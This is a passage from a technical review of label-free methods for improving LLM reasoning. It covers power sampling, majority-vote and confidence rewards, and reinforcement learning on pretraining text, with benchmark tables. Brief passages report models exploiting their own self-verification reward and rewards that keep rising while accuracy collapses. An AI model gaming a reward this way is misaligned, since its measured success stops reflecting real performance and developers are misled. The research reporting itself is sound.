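The gains from these methods are real, but they may not come from sampling from the power distribution. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that the samplers do not get close to that distribution with realistic amounts of computation.

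Karan and Du's method has difficulty with long passages because two versions of the same passage can have very different probabilities. Their log probabilities often differ by tens of units, and a difference of just 10 makes one version about 22,000 times as likely as the other. Whatever the value of α, the algorithm then accepts nearly every change that makes the text more likely and rejects nearly all others, so it effectively climbs towards more likely text and gets stuck.

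Another method, Power-SMC, extends many partial answers in parallel, gives each a weight, and periodically copies those with high weights. In one run with 64 partial answers, only about eight still had meaningful weight after 64 tokens, and the final answers came from six distinct beginnings.

If the samplers are really just searching for likely text, a simpler search should do nearly as well. Talwar and colleagues generated 16 answers at low temperature and kept the one with the highest average log-probability per token. In a second version, they stopped every 64 tokens, kept the four most likely partial answers, and copied them to replace the rest. On MATH500 with the Qwen2.5-7B base model, the results were:

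| Method | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0% |
| Low temperature | 63.1% |
| Best of 16 by likelihood | 67.2% |
| Best of 16, copying the likeliest partial answers | 70.0% |
| Power-SMC | 70.6% |

The version with copying reproduced over 90% of Power-SMC's gain over low-temperature sampling, while plain best-of-16 reproduced a little over half. On GPQA, plain best-of-16 outscored Power-SMC by less than a point on all three models tested.

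These accuracy comparisons did not include Karan and Du's own power sampling algorithm, but Tomihari and Sato tested it with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500. Power sampling averaged 71.4%, while choosing the likeliest of four low-temperature answers gave 75.6% and used about half as many tokens. Ji and colleagues had reported a lower accuracy, 68.4%, from choosing among 32 answers, possibly because they sampled or scored the candidates differently.

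The power distribution favours short answers because every extra token lowers the total probability of a text. If each token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 100 tokens is about 38,000 times as likely as one of 200, and raising this ratio to the fourth power gives about 2 × 10^18. When Talwar and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model to match the power distribution directly, its answers became far too short. The samplers avoid this collapse because they don't reach the power distribution they target.

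The same training raised the accuracy of the instruction-tuned version of the model on MATH500 from 73.1% to 78.4%. That version had already learned to write answers of a sensible length. On Phi-3.5, however, the training did worse than Power-SMC.

### A harder test

MATH500 is fairly easy for these models, so likely answers are often right. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on AIME, using two Qwen3 base models and versions of them that they had trained with GRPO.

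Power sampling gave no consistent benefit. With Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2025, it solved 13.75% of the problems, compared with 13.33% (four of 30) for greedy decoding and 22.9% after reinforcement learning. Across both model sizes and two years of the contest, reinforcement learning beat power sampling by 5.8 to 13.6 percentage points.

Long answers also caused problems. Power sampling nearly doubled the share of answers that never reached a conclusion, from 12.2% with ordinary sampling to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition, from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so a search for likely text may select it more often.

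To find out what the trained model did differently, Zhang and colleagues let the base model borrow some of its choices. At every position, both models read the text so far. If they agreed on the most likely next token, the base model sampled a token as usual. If they disagreed, the text continued with the trained model's top choice. This happened at about 4% of positions. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base with one attempt at each of 120 AIME problems:

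| Change to the base model | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 10.0% |
| Start every answer with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Start with "Alright" and use the base model's own top choice where the two disagree | 14.7% |
| Use the trained model's top choice where the two disagree | 18.4% |
| Use the trained model throughout | 19.3% |

When the base model took 4% of its tokens from the trained model, it recovered about 90% of the benefit of training. The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and copying that one word recovered about a third of the benefit. Most of the remaining benefit depended on using the trained model's choices, since the base model's own top choices at the same positions added only 1.5 points.

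Copying the trained model's habits was not enough. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" at points chosen by a simple rule cut accuracy to 4.5%. In the successful answers that Zhang and colleagues examined, three-quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording, and words such as "Wait" made up under 3%. A single borrowed token can have a large effect because the base model continues from it. Answers with borrowed tokens were nearly twice as long as the base model's own.

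This method runs both models at every step, so it is useful for studying training rather than as a low-compute replacement for it. The choices it borrows come from a model that learned from answer keys.

The same models show both this pattern and the one Yue and colleagues reported, although the two seem to conflict. With 256 attempts per problem, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 61.6% of the AIME problems and the trained model 61.4%. The base model could therefore reach about as many solutions, but it assigned them too little probability for a search based on its own probabilities to find them. With borrowed tokens, the base model solved 67.5%, significantly more than the trained model, though the gain over the base model alone could be due to chance.

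### How much of the gain sampling recovers

The share of reinforcement learning's improvement on MATH500 that power sampling recovered depends heavily on the baseline, as the table shows. The first four rows use Karan and Du's results, and the last three come from Zhang and colleagues.

| Model | Baseline temperature | Baseline | Power sampling | After GRPO | Share recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
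| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1 | 49.6% | 74.8% | 78.5% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.25 | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 49.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.25 | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% | 70% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.6 | 71.1% | 73.5% | 84.4% | 18% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.6 | 76.0% | 78.5% | 89.3% | 19% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.6 | 46.2% | 49.7% | 59.3% | 27% |

Power sampling looks best when compared with ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1, because some of its gains could be had without extra computation by lowering the temperature. Even allowing for this, the older Qwen models benefited much more than the other three. The two sets of experiments also used different training data and length limits, so it is unclear from the comparison which difference mattered. Tomihari and Sato say they cannot rule out that the models saw benchmark problems during pretraining. If the models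 did, likelihood would be a better guide to correctness on these tests than on new problems.

The GRPO models were trained only on mathematics, yet power sampling did not consistently beat them on other tasks. It beat GRPO on HumanEval for both Qwen2.5 models, but Ji and colleagues found that GRPO did better for DeepSeek-Math-7B. On GPQA the two methods were usually within a few points of each other.

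For small models on problems of moderate difficulty, searching for likely answers can recover from a fifth to most of the gain from reinforcement learning, and best-of-N by likelihood often works about as well as power sampling. On AIME, where right answers are seldom the likely ones, power sampling recovered almost none of the gain beyond what greedy decoding provided. Training with answer keys had taught the model which of its less likely choices were worth making.

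## Rewards taken from a model's own agreement and confidence

Power sampling leaves the model unchanged and uses more computation to search among its answers. A developer can instead keep reinforcement learning and replace the answer key with an intrinsic reward, computed only from the model's own outputs or probabilities. Some measure how well the model's samples agree with each other, and others measure its confidence as it writes. Both kinds of reward come from the model being trained, so their source changes during training.

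### Agreement and confidence as rewards

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, turns majority voting into a reward. The model trains on the test questions without the correct answers. For each question it writes 64 answers, and the most frequent final answer becomes the label. GRPO then trains the model on 32 of these answers, giving a reward of 1 to those that match the label and 0 to the rest. The model votes again each time a question comes up, so the labels can change as it learns.

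Suppose in a group of eight answers, three are 12, two are 15 and the other three are all different. Each 12 gets an advantage of +1.29, and every other answer gets −0.77. If 15 is the right answer, scoring against an answer key would have given each 15 an advantage of +1.73 and each 12 an advantage of −0.58.

TTRL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, though accuracy on GPQA fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Trained models could also beat the majority vote of the model they started from, which is surprising if that vote was their only training signal.

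Unlike voting, confidence rewards do not need final answers that a program can compare, so they can in principle apply to any text. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced Intuitor, which rewards "self-certainty". At each position in an answer, self-certainty measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token are from uniform. With a vocabulary of V tokens and probabilities p(j), the value at one position is

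−(1/V) × Σ log(V × p(j)),

and the reward is the average over all positions. In the three-colour language used earlier to explain perplexity, a model that gives each colour a probability of one third scores 0. Probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 score 0.51, and probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 score 1.98.

Other confidence rewards use different formulas. Below, T is the length of the answer, p_t is the model's distribution at position t, and y_t is the token the model generated there.

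| Reward | Formula |
| --- | --- |
| Majority vote | 1 if the final answer is the most frequent one, otherwise 0 |
| Self-certainty | average over t of KL(uniform, p_t) |
| Low entropy | minus the average over t of the entropy of p_t |
| Average log-probability | average over t of log p_t(y_t) |
| Sequence probability | product over t of p_t(y_t) |

In the Intuitor experiments, Qwen2.5-3B was trained on 7,500 MATH problems with three different rewards. LiveCodeBench tests programming, and CRUXEval-O tests whether a model can predict the output of a given program.

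| Reward | MATH500 | GSM8K | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 54.4% | 67.3% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| True labels | 63.6% | 82.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Majority vote | 63.6% | 82.0% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 61.2% | 79.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Rewards based on voting matched true labels in mathematics, and self-certainty came close while doing better on code. Some of these gains probably come from tidier output. With Intuitor, a 1.5-billion-parameter model went from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K. The model had tended to produce repetitive text before training, and it is very unlikely to have learned arithmetic from its own confidence.

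R-Zero also has a model write the problems. According to *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), the solver learns from majority votes, and the proposer gets the highest reward for problems on which the solver's confidence is about 50%. Absolute Zero divides the work similarly but checks answers with Python, whereas R-Zero has no such check to catch a wrong majority answer.

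### How a majority grows

Let p be the probability that the model gives its majority answer, and β the strength of the drift penalty. If a round of training reached its ideal result, the formula from Korbak and colleagues would make the new probability

p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

If the majority answer starts with probability p = 0.40 and β = 1, three rounds raise it to 0.64, 0.83 and then 0.93. The formula gives the same numbers whether or not that answer is right. If the right answer instead starts at 0.30, it falls to 0.18, 0.08 and then 0.03.

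This calculation measures drift from the latest model in every round. If the penalty always measured drift from the original model instead, it would cap the majority answer at 0.64, although a weak penalty would raise that cap very close to 1.

Real updates are smaller because each training step moves only part of the way to the ideal. When He and colleagues trained a model on a single MATH problem, the majority answer's probability rose from 12.7% at step 1 to 39.4% at step 10 and 99.8% at step 50.

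They prove that p converges to 1 if the majority answer never changes and every update makes at least a minimum amount of progress. At best, the remaining distance to 1 is eventually multiplied by e^(−1/β) each round, a reduction of about 63% when β = 1. The final model gives only the original majority answer, and the chains of thought that lead to it keep their relative probabilities.

The proof depends mainly on the first assumption. He et al. checked it on four problems, drawing 1,024 samples at each step, and the majority answer never changed. But they trained on each problem separately, so the check doesn't show whether learning from other problems could change the majority. They only sketch the proof for several of the other rewards, and self-certainty needs a separate analysis.

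### Early gains, then collapse

He et al., who include several of TTRL's developers, trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, using majority votes for the reward in one run and true labels in another. At first, the majority-vote run matched or beat the true-label run on the AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023 mathematics contests. Then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising.

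Tuning did not prevent this. They varied the sampling temperature, the mini-batch size, the drift penalty and the number of rollouts for five intrinsic rewards, and training eventually degraded under nearly every setting. A run that combined the most stable choices still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

Rewarding sequence probability led to very short answers, the same bias that affects the power distribution. Rewarding low entropy or average log-probability led to repetition, which power sampling sometimes produces too. The majority-voting and self-certainty rewards degraded most slowly.

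To see how training affects individual answers, He and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the model on each of 25 MATH problems, using average log-probability as the reward. In 22 of the 25 runs, training only reinforced the model's initial preference, right or wrong. Of the other three, two went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

Yet training on one problem could help with another. A further experiment used six problems on which the highest-reward answer was mostly wrong, again training the model on each separately. Training reinforced the model's mistakes on those six, but the model began to solve two problems it had not trained on and had previously got wrong.

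Training also stayed stable over 600 steps on small datasets of 32 or 128 problems, but collapsed on datasets of 512 or more. Training on 32 problems improved results on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 even when the problems were chosen because their majority answers were almost all wrong. He and colleagues suggest that the model memorises a few answers without changing much overall, and they measured about half as much drift with 32 problems as with 512. GRPO may also contribute to the stability, since a problem's advantages vanish once all its samples agree. This would explain why TTRL, which trains on one small benchmark at a time, appears so much more stable than training with the same reward on a large dataset.

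The time to collapse may help predict how much a model will gain from ordinary RLVR. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse under majority-vote training also gained more from RLVR, and measuring the time to collapse took 5.6 times fewer tokens than running RLVR on all of them. The measurement requires an answer key, because He and colleagues define collapse as the step at which the accuracy of the rewards drops below 1%, although they present it as a test that needs no key.

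For contrast, another experiment based the reward on the model's own judgements of its solutions. The task was the Countdown puzzle, in which a player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Solutions are hard to find but easy to verify. Around step 200 the judgements became less accurate as the model found ways to exploit them, but they recovered, and true performance kept rising. Both base models did better with this reward than with average log-probability. An instruction-tuned model improved from above 60% to over 80%.

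He and colleagues class self-verification as an external reward, although the verdict comes from the same model. It differs from a vote because the model works through the arithmetic of a particular answer instead of reporting which answer it tends to give. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model managed this with only one of two checking prompts, and Countdown is among the easiest tasks to check.

### Why wrong labels can cancel

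The single-problem theory does not explain how a model can become more accurate than its own majority vote. On MATH-500, the majority vote over 64 samples from the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right 66.4% of the time, while single answers after TTRL were right 83.4% of the time. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that this happens because of how training combines problems.

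Reinforcement learning adds up the parameter changes computed from every problem in a batch and applies the total to one shared set of parameters. At batch sizes of 64 to 128, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong label therefore has little effect on the output for its own problem, but the errors from many wrong labels matter if they accumulate.

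Suppose each problem in a batch contributes 1 unit of useful change in a common direction, and 30% of the problems also contribute 5 units of error. If the errors point in unrelated directions, they add up like the steps of a random walk, in proportion to the square root of their number:

| Problems in the batch | Useful change | Errors in unrelated directions | Errors in one direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
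| 10 | 10 | about 9 | 15 |
| 100 | 100 | about 27 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | about 87 | 1,500 |

A large batch makes unrelated errors negligible, however common they are, but it does not remove errors in a shared direction, because those grow as fast as the useful change.

Wilson and colleagues tested this on five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. For the same set of answers, they computed one update from majority votes and another from true labels, then measured the cosine between them, which is 1 if the updates point in the same direction, 0 if their directions are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Two batches give somewhat different updates even with true labels, so they corrected for that noise. The corrected cosine was 1 on every model, within the margin of error. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, and the voting update still pushed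 the model towards the right answer on 82% of them.

They then deliberately corrupted true labels. Flipping 20% of them at random left the cosine at about 1. Flipping 20% by a rule that marked the longest right answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers right cut it to 0.29. Flipping about 31% by the same rule produced an update that pointed slightly away from the correct direction.

Majority-vote errors behaved like the random flips. A model might drop a minus sign in one problem and miscount cases in another, two mistakes with little in common. Confidence rewards are biased towards confident-sounding text on every problem. For Intuitor's reward, corrected for answer length, the cosine was 0.94 to 0.97 on Qwen models and 0.76 to 0.79 on instruction-tuned Llama models. A misconception that affected many problems would harm voting in the same way.

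True labels still worked better than votes. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base separately with vote labels and true labels, and tested it on MATH-500 after 20 steps. The accuracy of a single answer rose by 23.7 percentage points with votes and by 26.2 with true labels. But the accuracy of a 64-sample vote rose only from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes, compared with 84.5% with true labels. Training with votes mostly taught the model to give in one attempt the answer it would otherwise have reached by vote. Still, of 66 difficult test problems with a wrong majority answer, 13 had a right one after this training, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce.

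### Reconciling cancellation with collapse

The two papers conflict less than their main claims suggest, because the convergence theorem covers one problem in isolation, while Wilson and colleagues study what happens when many problems share an update. The six-problem experiment by He and colleagues had already shown that such sharing can help. They also found that very small mini-batches make collapse happen sooner, as one would expect if errors need a large batch to cancel.

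The papers also differ in training length. Wilson and colleagues trained for 26 steps, with one model and two runs per reward, while the most stable run in the other study lasted about 1,000 steps. The shorter runs already show hints of trouble. After 20 steps, the gap between the voting reward and true accuracy had grown from 9 points to 15, but it stayed at 9 to 10 points when training used true labels. Errors from different steps were also slightly aligned, with an average cosine of 0.03, and they accumulated a little faster than a random walk would.

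In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence that wrong labels eventually do harm. When they removed only the wrong majority labels, training remained stable on three Qwen3 models. With all the labels, performance rose and then collapsed, and the labels became less accurate before the collapse. So wrong labels can cancel out within a step and still cause a collapse over hundreds of steps, probably because small shared errors change the model and its majority votes then become less accurate.

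Wilson and colleagues expect trouble when the same problems are repeated, because errors on them have time to accumulate, but He and colleagues found that repeating 32 problems for 600 steps was safer than using thousands of different ones. The vanishing advantages described above may explain this, but neither paper tests it.

Removing wrong labels requires knowing which ones are wrong, so Wang and colleagues also developed a method that uses a limited number of true labels. A small classifier predicts which votes are unreliable and which of those would be most useful to correct. With true labels for 20% of the samples, the method beat TTRL and substantially narrowed the gap to full supervision.

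Other repairs are meant to make the vote itself more useful. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a vote discards everything except the most common answer. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when the consensus is strong, and uses negative labels to rule answers out. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a tool that can overturn a popular wrong answer, which is closer to restoring a verifier than to doing without one. As late as November 2026, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) noted that the field lacked a formal framework for deciding when self-generated labels are reliable.

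### Confidence rewards on code

Two correct programs can look completely different, so a simple vote does not work for code. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore tested four confidence rewards, including self-certainty, on 6,753 programming problems. Their main model had 1.5 billion parameters and had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

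Confidence rewards were competitive early in training. On LiveCodeBench, the model trained with the low-entropy reward scored 16.6% at step 30, compared with 15.4% at step 100 for the model trained with real software tests. Scores under all four confidence rewards then levelled off or declined, with self-certainty down to 9.3% by step 200. The models trained on confidence also learned to do less of the inference-time computation that reasoning models depend on. Their average answer length fell from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100, compared with about 5,300 for the model trained with tests.

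He and colleagues had suggested that averaging over the length of an answer would probably reduce the bias towards short answers. All four rewards in the code study did this, but the answers still got shorter. Training also made the model more confident in both correct and incorrect programs, so its confidence became a less reliable sign of correctness and therefore a weaker reward.

Jin and colleagues also asked whether confidence rewards could provide a warm-up for training with real tests. After 50 steps of self-certainty training, 40 steps with real tests brought the model to 15.1%, about the same as training with tests from scratch, so the short warm-up had no clear benefit for final accuracy. Starting from step 105 instead reached only 12.0%. Training on the benchmark's own 279 problems delayed the collapse to about step 70 but didn't prevent it, so the safety of small datasets may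 not extend to confidence rewards or to code.

*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) tries to make the gains last by comparing patterns of self-certainty between answers and using the comparison selectively, instead of always rewarding higher average self-certainty.

### Random rewards and contaminated tests

A label-free method can raise a benchmark score even if its reward is not a good substitute for labels. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues showed that Qwen-Math models can improve even when their rewards are random, as Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) recount in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*. A random reward contains no information about which answers are right, so the training must have brought out abilities the models already had.

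One explanation is contamination. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), by Mingqi Wu and colleagues, attributes unreliable results in reinforcement learning to benchmark problems that models had already seen. If a model has memorised part of a test, almost any training that makes its output more consistent could help it recall the answers. This would inflate the scores of every method in this section, as well as those of power sampling. Contamination may not be the only cause, since training can also fix formatting or favour a style of reasoning that suits the model.

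A convincing test of a label-free reward should therefore compare it with random rewards, include models from outside the Qwen family, and use problems newer than the models' training data. TTRL passes part of this test, because it also improved models outside the Qwen family. Instruction-tuned models from Meta and Mistral gained 5 to 18 points on MATH-500, compared with 20 to 40 for Qwen2.5 base models.

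*Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (Wen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents VIGOR, a method that rewards answers that would change the model's parameters least if it trained on them, with a correction for length. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 69.8% on three mathematics benchmarks after training with this reward, compared with 67.1% after training with true labels. These results call for more caution because, before training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 43% on GSM8K, while the smaller Qwen2.5-3B scored 68%. The larger model is unlikely to be worse at school arithmetic, so much of its improvement probably came from answering in the expected form. Wen and colleagues tested only Qwen2.5 models.

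### A reward from a second model

Gorbett and Shirazi's method, Cross-Model Entropy, takes the reward from a different model. The reward is higher when that model assigns the answer's tokens higher probability. The generator cannot raise this reward just by agreeing with itself, and the method needs no final answer to compare, so it can handle open-ended requests.

They trained models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of preference data, and discarded the preferences. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the answers to 805 new prompts. The trained models beat their starting versions in 52.5% to 71.4% of comparisons, counting ties as half. For one of the models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gorbett and Shirazi varied the source of the reward:

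| Second model | Wins against the untrained model |
| --- | --- |
| Random weights | 55.8% |
| Another copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B | 63.0% |
| A larger model from Google's Gemma family | 70.0% |

Even the model with random weights produced a small improvement, so this control is worth running. The rest of the gain depended on what the second model had learned, much of it from supervised training, since the Gemma model had already been trained to follow instructions. The method therefore needs no new labels, but it still benefits from the labels used in that earlier training.

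Gorbett and Shirazi describe their method as matching a version of the open model OLMo trained on human preference data, but it won only 44% of comparisons against that version. A second model also rewards text to which it assigns high probability, whether or not the text is true, so a mistake that is probable under both models can still earn a high reward. Gorbett and Shirazi saw no collapse, but they did not test long training runs, where the other intrinsic rewards failed.

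## Learning to reason from ordinary text

Votes and confidence scores draw only on the model, so they cannot correct a mistake that the model makes consistently. Ordinary text provides an outside check because the next words are already written. A developer can stop a document partway through, have the model write a thought, and compare its prediction with the real continuation. The developer then rewards thoughts that improve the prediction. Nobody has to grade answers, and almost any document can be used for training.

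### Quiet-STaR

An earlier method, STaR, sampled chains of thought for sets of questions with known answers and trained the model on those that reached the right one. Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024), in *Quiet-STaR*, replaced the answer key with the next few words of a web page. Their training has three steps:

1. After every token in a passage, the model writes several short thoughts.
2. A small added network decides how far each thought should change the model's original prediction.
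3. Each thought's reward is the log-probability that the resulting prediction gives to the next few true tokens, minus the average for all thoughts at that position. Reinforcement learning then makes the above-average thoughts more likely.

For example, when reading a page about magnesium nitride, the model began to write out the reaction between magnesium and nitrogen in one of its thoughts. This helped it predict that the procedure starts with heating the metal.

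Zelikman and colleagues started from the base version of Mistral 7B and trained it mostly on OpenWebMath, a collection of technical web pages. They then asked it to answer questions without visible working. Accuracy rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. Training on C4, a broader collection of web text, gave smaller gains, to 8.1% and 42.6%. Longer thoughts helped more, although in several runs accuracy eventually fell as training continued.

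Asking the model to reason step by step helped far more than these silent thoughts did. With a majority vote over eight step-by-step answers, the original model scored 40.6% on 128 GSM8K questions, and adding silent thoughts raised this to 47.7%.

The thoughts barely improved the model's predictions on average, and helped mainly at difficult points, such as the name of a theorem or the start of the next step in a proof. Writing thoughts after every token also takes a lot of computation. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) trains the model in stages until it can predict without writing thoughts.

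### Rewarding a correct next token

*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) has the model write a full chain of thought before predicting the next token. The reward is 1 if the prediction exactly matches the text and 0 otherwise. A prediction can cover several tokens, as long as it ends at a token boundary. GRPO then compares eight rollouts for each position.

The training text was 4,428 competition mathematics problems with their solutions. A small model first picked out the positions where the next token was hard to guess. Training then ran for 1,000 steps of 256 positions each, so it rewarded predictions at only about 256,000 positions. Each rollout could be up to 8,192 tokens long.

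The starting model, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Even so, it was very bad at this task before training:

| Model and method | Accuracy on easier tokens | Accuracy on the hardest tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model, predicting directly | 41.6% | 20.4% |
| Starting model, thinking first | 3.3% | 1.4% |
| After reinforcement pre-training, thinking first | 45.1% | 23.8% |

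Some of the initial failure came from an unclear prompt, since rewording it could double the starting accuracy. Direct prediction is a fairer baseline than that starting accuracy, and the trained model beat it by about 3 points while using far more computation per token.

The trained model also did better on other tests. It scored 71.1% on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, compared with 68.9% for the starting model. On 200 questions with checkable answers, it scored 56.3%, compared with 51.2%. After a further round of RLVR, the trained model scored 58.3% and the starting model 52.7%.

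Dong and colleagues also continued ordinary next-token training on the same text, and the model's score on the 200 questions fell to 10.7%. This is a weak baseline for their method because training on short written solutions probably made the model lose the long chains of thought it had learned from R1. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested their method on a standard base model.

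### Rewarding a gain in probability

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, did start from base models. Their reward for a thought is

ln(probability of the true next token with the thought) − ln(its probability without the thought).

The probability without the thought comes from a slowly updated copy of the same model. If a thought raises the true token's probability from 0.2 to 0.5, it earns ln(0.5/0.2) = ln 2.5, or about 0.92. The table compares this with Dong and colleagues' reward, assuming that the model samples its prediction from the same probabilities:

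| Probability without the thought | Probability with it | RLP reward | Chance of a correct-token reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | +0.92 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.69 | 10% |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | +2.30 | 1% |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | +0.10 | 99% |

The difference matters most for unlikely tokens. If each rollout has a 1% chance of success, all eight fail 92% of the time, and GRPO gets no learning signal from them. RLP still gives a higher reward to a thought that made the true token ten times as likely than to one that made no difference.

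The average reward equals the reduction in prediction error, measured in log-probability, compared with the copy that does not think. An average reward of 0.1 per token would correspond to about 10% lower perplexity.

In the experiments, the model wrote 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens each for one randomly chosen token per document. Long thoughts were essential, since the average score with a 64-token limit was 11.5%, far below the untrained model's.

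Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on documents totalling 1 billion tokens, and compared the result with ordinary next-token training on the same text:

| Test | Before | Ordinary training | RLP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH500 | 48.5% | 57.5% | 58.5% |
| GSM8K | 54.2% | 72.9% | 74.5% |
| MMLU | 50.1% | 42.0% | 56.1% |
| MMLU-Pro | 28.2% | 27.8% | 34.6% |

In mathematics, ordinary training on this text produced nearly as large a gain as RLP. RLP's advantage came mostly from the broader exams, where ordinary training lowered scores or barely changed them. After all the models received the same supervised training and RLVR, RLP led ordinary training by 1.6 to 2.5 points on these four tests.

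That comparison used the same amount of text for both methods but not the same amount of computation, since writing thoughts takes much more computation than reading. In a better test, Hatamizadeh and colleagues gave ordinary training 35 times as much text to equalise the computation. RLP still averaged 43.4% against 38.0%, from a starting point of 34.2%. They also ran Dong and colleagues' method from the same base model with equal computation, and it scored 35.7% against RLP's 42.9%.

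The largest gain came on a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model that had already trained on 19.8 trillion tokens. After RLP on another 250 million tokens, it averaged 61.3%, compared with 42.8% for a version that continued ordinary training to 20 trillion. After both received the usual later training, the gap shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8. Evidently, the later training would have produced much of RLP's gain anyway.

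### Predicting whole sentences

An exact match with the next token is a narrow target. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, had the model predict the next sentence, or a missing one, and used another model to judge whether the prediction meant the same as the original. They first trained the base model on instruction data so that it could follow the task. The table shows single-attempt accuracy for Qwen3-4B-Base:

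| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 39.8% | 7.3% | 4.5% |
| Instruction data | 83.6% | 20.6% | 21.9% |
| Instruction data, then sentence prediction | 87.4% | 27.2% | 27.2% |
| Instruction data, then RLVR | 89.1% | 27.6% | 27.7% |
| All three | 90.6% | 29.9% | 29.0% |

On AIME, rewarding a model for predicting sentences worked almost as well as rewarding it based on an answer key. But Li and colleagues had added selected mathematical questions and answers to the web text, so part of the training data resembled an answer key.

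*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin et al., 2026) relied even more on another model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b inserted thoughts into pretraining text, and Llama-3-8B learned to imitate them. Llama then wrote its own thoughts and continuations, which gpt-oss-120b compared with the original text. After a final round of RLVR, the model averaged 38% on five reasoning benchmarks, compared with 12% when RLVR was applied directly to the base model. It also scored more than twice as high as a model given intermediate training on the raw text. This is strong evidence that Llama benefited from reading and practising explicit reasoning, but the reasoning came from a model that had already learned to reason.

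### Rewarding the probability of a reference answer

Many datasets pair questions with good reference answers, but no program can check a new answer. A developer can still have the model think about a question and then measure the probability it assigns to the reference answer, though someone has to supply that answer.

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt et al., 2026) compares several versions of this reward. VeriFree uses the probability that the model would reproduce the whole reference answer exactly. RLPR averages the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Other methods use the log-probability of the whole answer. Native Reasoning Training, introduced in *Native Reasoning Models* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026), has a version that weights each token by −ln(p), where p is the token's probability without a preceding thought, so difficult tokens count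 for more.

Suppose the reference answer has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 before any thinking. One thought raises the difficult token to 0.3, and another raises only the two easy tokens, to 0.99:

| Reward | No thought | Helps with the difficult token | Helps with the easy tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole-answer probability (VeriFree) | 0.081 | 0.243 | 0.098 |
| Average token probability (RLPR) | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
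| Log-probability | −2.51 | −1.41 | −2.32 |
| Weighted sum (Native Reasoning Training) | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.44 |

RLPR rewards the two thoughts almost equally, although only one helps with the part the model could not already predict. Wang and colleagues suggest this is why their RLPR runs collapsed into short, trivial reasoning, while their own method kept producing long chains of thought.

Wang and colleagues trained three base models on 200,000 general question-answer pairs. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 56.2% on nine benchmarks when trained with the weighted reward, compared with 50.8% for RLPR, 48.1% for VeriFree and 46.0% for imitating the answers. It scored 76.0% on GSM8K, against 29.0% with imitation, while instruction following was nearly the same (59.0% against 58.3%). The researchers wrote their own versions of the competing methods, and the original developers might have tuned them better.

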